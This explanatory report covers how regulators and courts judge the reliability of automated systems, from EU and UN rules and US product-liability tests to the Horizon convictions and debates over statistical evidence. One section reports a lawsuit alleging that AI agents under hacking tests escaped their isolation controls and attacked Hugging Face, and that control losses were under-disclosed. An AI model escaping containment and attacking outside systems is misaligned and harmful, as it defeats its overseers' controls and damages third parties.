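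A broader UN regulation covers automated driving in general. A working group approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote that June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on performance after release. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA acts mostly through investigations and recalls.

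### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's reliability requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in lifts. The Act applies to so many uses of AI that it could hardly set one failure rate for all of them.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, throughout the system's life. As with machinery, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain and give users information and training. The provider must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance and suited to the system's purpose.

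Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as tampering with its training data. The provider can use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness.

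The Act leaves numerical limits to providers and technical standards. A company that sells a tool for screening job applications could decide that the tool may wrongly reject up to 2% of suitable candidates, and then test it against that limit. The test cannot show whether 2% is appropriate, but setting the limit beforehand prevents the company from choosing a lenient one after seeing the results.

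These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards explaining how to meet them were late. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the requirements until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Articles 9 and 15 do not apply to general-purpose models themselves, but providers of the most capable ones have separate duties to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

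### Where regulators use rates and where they use design rules

The older safety regimes divide the work between the two kinds of evidence in similar ways.

| Sector | Hardware | Software | Worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Failure rates | Prescribed objectives, with no rate | A rate of 10⁻⁹ and no single failure |
| Industrial systems under IEC 61508 | Failure rates and some required redundancy | Prescribed methods, sometimes with statistical tests | The lowest rates and the most demanding methods |
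| British nuclear power | Failure rates | Good development and independent checks, including tests | A limited claim for software, plus a different backup |
| EU machinery | Failure rates for safety circuits | Rules against dangerous control faults | Removal of the hazard first, then guards |

Regulators use failure rates for hardware largely because makers have sold millions of similar valves and switches and can count how many fail. A new program has no such record, so regulators ask how its developers built it. When a failure could kill hundreds of people, they want both kinds of evidence, since either the rate or the design argument could be wrong.

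Learned models do not fit this division. They are usually too new and change too often to have a failure record like a valve's, and engineers have not had decades to learn which development methods produce good models. Regulators have responded by limiting what a model can do, as with machines that learn, or by judging the whole product by its results, as with the EU's figure for deaths per hour. Limiting the model works where the danger can be confined. Cars share the road with people, so their regulators have to rely much more on judging results.

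## What liability law and the rules of evidence require

A product can meet every regulatory requirement and still injure someone, who may then sue the manufacturer. In American courts, compliance usually helps the manufacturer's case but rarely decides it. The court judges a single injury after the fact, and a low failure rate may have little bearing on that judgment.

### Two tests for a defective design

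American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design was defective. Under the older test, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors can easily apply this test to a parked car that catches fire, but they have more trouble with a lane-keeping system in fog, because ordinary consumers have no clear idea how it should behave.

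The other test, from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), compares the product with one the manufacturer could have made. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts often weigh costs against benefits, much as Judge Learned Hand did for negligence in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if

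B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, including any loss of usefulness, P is the probability that it would prevent an injury, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a company's robotaxis injure 20 people over a distance in which human drivers would have injured 100. One of the 20 is a cyclist, hit because the car's software discarded a certain kind of radar reflection. Correcting the software would have cost $200,000 and had a 50% chance of preventing a $1 million injury somewhere in the fleet. The expected benefit was 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $500,000, which is more than the correction would have cost, so the company should have made it. The cars still injure 80% fewer people than human drivers would, but the liability test compares the design the company sold with the one it could have sold, not with human drivers.

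Averages matter again if the alternative design has side effects. The *Restatement* says an alternative that would have protected the plaintiff is not enough if it creates equal or greater dangers elsewhere. If the correction had made the cars brake for harmless reflections and caused three rear-end injuries, the company could defend its original design with data on both versions.

### The fleet's record or the individual crash

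Mark Geistfeld (2017), a law professor at New York University, argues in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* that aggregate data should settle whether a self-driving system's design is adequate. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so judging the design means judging how the whole fleet drives. In his view, a crash by a properly working car does not prove a defect if the manufacturer has tested the system enough to show that it is reasonably safe and has warned buyers about the remaining risk. He would still hold the manufacturer liable if a programming error made the system malfunction.

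His approach would make liability predictable. Without it, a manufacturer might have to defend the same software before hundreds of juries, each of which sees one injured person and none of the people the software saved. Fear of those juries' verdicts could delay cars that would reduce deaths.

In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose judging each crash by whether a competent, careful human driver would have avoided it, rather than by fleet averages. If such a driver would have avoided it, the computer driver was negligent and the manufacturer should pay. Under this standard, an injured pedestrian would need to show only that the car ran a red light, without hiring experts to find a defect in millions of lines of code or in a learned model.

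The comparison with human drivers is persuasive. A driver who runs a red light after 30 years without an accident still has to compensate the person he hits, and no court would excuse him on the grounds that he is safer than average.

Geistfeld's supporters can object that manufacturers get no credit here for the crashes they prevent, but manufacturers do benefit, because they face fewer claims. If human drivers would have been at fault for 70 of the 100 injuries in the earlier example, and the robotaxis for 15 of their 20, the manufacturer pays for 15 injuries, whereas motorists and their insurers would have paid for 70. That advantage could disappear if juries award far more against companies than against motorists.

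Geistfeld's distinction between a malfunction and a properly working system is also hard to apply to a learned model, which has no precise specification. If a car fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume, engineers may disagree about whether the model malfunctioned or reached the limit of its ability. Fleet data are better suited to deciding whether a company acted recklessly by putting its cars on the road at all. Koopman and Widen's standard is fairer and easier to use for compensating one injured person.

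### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle and two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

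In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jury decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make the driver inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

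Tesla had long published statistics that seemed to show Autopilot was safe. For the first quarter of 2019 it reported one accident per 2.87 million miles with Autopilot on, compared with one crash per 436,000 miles for American cars in general. Mendel Singer, a statistician who testified for the plaintiffs, told the jury that such comparisons had no scientific basis.

Tesla's own figures show that most of the gap between the accident rate with Autopilot on and the national rate had nothing to do with Autopilot. With Autopilot off, Tesla drivers had one accident per 1.76 million miles, which is already four times as far as the national figure. With it on, they drove about 1.6 times farther per accident than with it off, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer anyway.

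Tesla's manual said that the steering feature was meant for highways, but the car let McGee use it on a road that ended at a T-junction. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have used its maps to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. This restriction would have kept whatever safety benefit Autopilot had on highways, so better statistics would not have answered the plaintiffs' argument about the design.

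Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2015 that plaintiffs do not have to prove a reasonable alternative design, but they may use one as evidence. A map-based limit on where the system could operate was strong evidence here because it was cheap and Tesla already had the maps.

Tesla's strongest reply was about causation. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and Tesla said that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles. The jury evidently believed that Autopilot had contributed to his inattention, but it assigned him two-thirds of the blame.

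Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing in part that references to Elon Musk's statements had misled the jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies urged that court not to create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

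Their worry is reasonable if juries can pick any feature that would have prevented a particular crash. But American negligence law has never let an industry completely set its own standard. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs had no radios.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

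An American plaintiff may struggle to prove what was wrong with a learned model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products marketed from 9 December 2026, makes this easier for claimants in the EU. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether sold in a device, as a download or as an online service, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

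A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, whether it can continue to learn after it is sold, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. They cannot find a product defective merely because a better one exists. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later from its own updates or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

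Claimants must still prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but in several situations the court has to presume part of this.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence when it had to | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect |
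| The product is defective, and the harm is of a kind that typically results from such a defect | That the defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row could matter most for AI. The directive's introduction gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

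The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and either measured failure rates or design guarantees might help. Suppose a patient on a morphine pump receives an overdose. If the manufacturer can show that the pump's limiter was working that day, the overdose must have had another cause.

Whether a low failure rate makes the pump an unlikely cause of an overdose depends on how common the other causes are. If the pump delivers too much once in a million treatments, while nurses load morphine of the wrong strength once in 100,000, the chance that the pump caused the overdose is about 1 in 11. If nurses make the mistake only once in 10 million treatments, the chance is about 10 in 11, although the pump is as reliable as before.

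A high measured failure rate can also count against a manufacturer by establishing that a product is defective, although a low rate does not establish that the product is safe enough. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that if devices of one series have an abnormally high risk of failure, a court may treat every device in the series as defective. Patients did not have to prove that their own device was faulty, which would have been an unreasonable requirement for a pacemaker that surgeons had removed as a precaution.

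### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were being tested for hacking ability and got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

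Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The suit relies on a state law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which protects communities from interference with rights they share. It does not claim that OpenAI sold a defective product. By contrast, Florida's June suit includes claims of negligence and strict liability (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*).

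The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. A failure rate can't be calculated without the number of tests, but California can still use the counts as evidence that OpenAI knew its controls could fail and misled the public about it.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point may make the company look less careless than its competitors, but it also supports the claim that the danger was foreseeable. California is asking the court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

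### Error rates in American courtrooms

Courts also have to judge a machine's reliability when its output is evidence about something else, such as whose fingerprint was on a gun. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. Judges may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether other scientists generally accept it.

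The error rate is a statistical claim that judges can examine. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed an FBI study in which fingerprint examiners wrongly declared six matches in 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people. That is about one error in 605, but the Council wanted jurors to hear that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306, the upper bound at 95% confidence.

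Controls on how a method is used matter because an error rate measured in a study applies only to people who use the method as the study's examiners did. A laboratory that skips a second examiner's check, or accepts prints that are more smudged, may have a much higher rate. Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, therefore also requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case.

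A party might avoid the conditions on expert opinion by offering a computer's output without an expert. LexBlog's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) describes proposed Rule 707, which would close this loophole by making such output meet the same conditions. The rule would cover, for example, an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis, but it would exempt simple scientific instruments.

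In May, after a public comment period, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action on the proposal and planned further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years.

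Some critics fear that the rule would encourage parties to present AI evidence without an expert witness. Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that courts already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right that rejecting the rule would not make parties call an expert. But even with the rule, opposing lawyers would have nobody to ask whether the tests behind an error rate resembled the case at hand, and they would have to find their own expert.

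### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69. It worried that good evidence might fail on a technicality, and it accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office also wanted the repeal. Parliament had already repealed the equivalent section for civil cases without replacing it with a presumption, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Lawyers relied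 on the presumption in civil cases anyway. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, recalls that it came up in the closing speeches when a bank customer disputed cash machine withdrawals.

The repeal took effect as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches as independent businesses, had to make up any difference between the cash in their branch and the amount that Horizon showed. When they could not, the Post Office often prosecuted them:

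1. The prosecution presented Horizon's figures, which showed that money was missing.
2. The court presumed that Horizon was working correctly.
3. To challenge this, the subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault.
4. That evidence was in technical records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu, which had no matching duty to show what might be wrong with the system, as Computer Weekly points out.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. The legal presumption that computers work correctly contributed to the convictions, because it meant that prosecutors seldom had to prove that Horizon worked. The Post Office's failure to disclose faults it knew about also contributed.

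There were 90 such convictions in the eleven years before 1999, most of them after an early version of Horizon came into use. The yearly average then rose from about 8 to about 55. A sevenfold increase should have made somebody check whether the new system was reporting false losses, even though a better accounting system might also expose more theft.

One of Horizon's faults shows that the Law Commission was wrong about obvious errors. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, leaving her accounts £24,000 short. Fujitsu found 112 similar events at 88 branches over the previous five years.

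Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby and Thomas (2020) criticise the legal presumption that computers operate correctly in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*. They point out that all but the smallest programs contain faults, so courts are presuming something that is almost certainly false. Many of these faults appear only in rare circumstances, so a clerk can truthfully say that the computer has always seemed to work even when the figure before the court is wrong. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) adds that the presumption is hardest on people who have no access to the system they are challenging.

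IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) announced a remedy that Ladkin, Littlewood and several lawyers had proposed at the request of the Ministry of Justice. A party that relies on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults, its history of changes and any audit reports. If these gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove that the record was right. Disclosure would add little burden in routine cases, because a competent developer keeps this information anyway.

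### Slow reform in England

The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to bring back section 69. In March she proposed a milder version, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her March proposal would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts would have had to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable.

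The minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment. Ministers worry that computers now produce so much evidence that proving each computer reliable would overwhelm the courts. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, replied that France, Germany and India are stricter than England about such evidence and that their criminal courts still function. He was willing to give the government's plan a chance but noted that it would leave the presumption in place.

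The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on evidence from computers. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June, left that part of the rules unchanged, so the presumption still stands.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, told the Ministry that neither the old section 69 nor the presumption suits AI systems whose results are probabilities. Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly matches 1 innocent person in 1,000. When it does, it is still operating as its developers expected. A certificate that the computer was "operating properly" would be true, but it would not help the court decide whether a particular match was correct.

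### Gatecrashers and general error rates

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what a system's error rate proves in a single case, even when the rate is known and very low. The standard example comes from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, and the probability that he did not pay is 50.1%. If that is enough, the organisers can win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

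Most people think that the defendant should not lose. A verdict against him still seems wrong if only 10 people paid and the probability is 99%, so the low percentage is not the reason. Yet many people would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right only 90% of the time.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) explain the difference in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the spectator had paid, the eyewitness would probably not have said that he climbed the fence. The attendance figures would have been almost the same whether he paid or not.

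They think courts should care about sensitivity because the law should give people an incentive to obey it, not because sensitivity matters for its own sake. If courts hold spectators liable on attendance figures alone, a spectator gains nothing by paying, because he is as likely to lose in court either way. Paying does protect him if courts insist on evidence about what he did.

A computer record can be sensitive too. If no money was missing from a branch, Horizon would probably have shown no shortfall. But suppose the subpostmaster says that the shortfall was an error, and the prosecutor answers only that Horizon is right 99.98% of the time. That percentage would be practically the same whether or not the system had failed in her branch that month, so it has the same weakness as the attendance figures. The log of what happened when she pressed the key would differ if the system had failed.

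Frederick Schauer answers this kind of argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) by arguing that supposedly individual evidence also depends on generalisations. Jurors believe an eyewitness because people with good eyesight and no grudge are usually right. If a court insists on sensitive evidence, and so rejects a device that is wrong once in 1,000 cases and relies on witnesses who are wrong once in 10, it will make about a hundred times as many mistakes, which can include convicting innocent defendants.

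Schauer's reply succeeds if the error rate comes from cases like the one before the court. An error rate averaged over all Horizon accounts would not have met that condition. Suppose 12,000 branches each close their accounts monthly, producing 144,000 accounts a year, and Horizon creates a false shortfall in 1 account in 5,000. That is about 29 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 29, half of all shortfalls are false, although 99.98% of accounts are free of such errors. The Post Office prosecuted people because of shortfalls, so a court could learn very little about the defendants from the average over all accounts.

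In the 2019 civil trial that exposed faults in the Post Office's Horizon computer system, the Post Office's expert calculated from figures for the whole system that faults were very unlikely to have caused the claimants' losses. The judge gave the calculation no weight because of the assumptions behind it.

Courts have less reason to reject statistics when the right error rate is known, but they can often get evidence about the individual output as well. British police stations use breath-testing machines that measure a sample of known alcohol content before and after each suspect's test. If the machine were reading too high during the suspect's test, one of those checks would probably show it.
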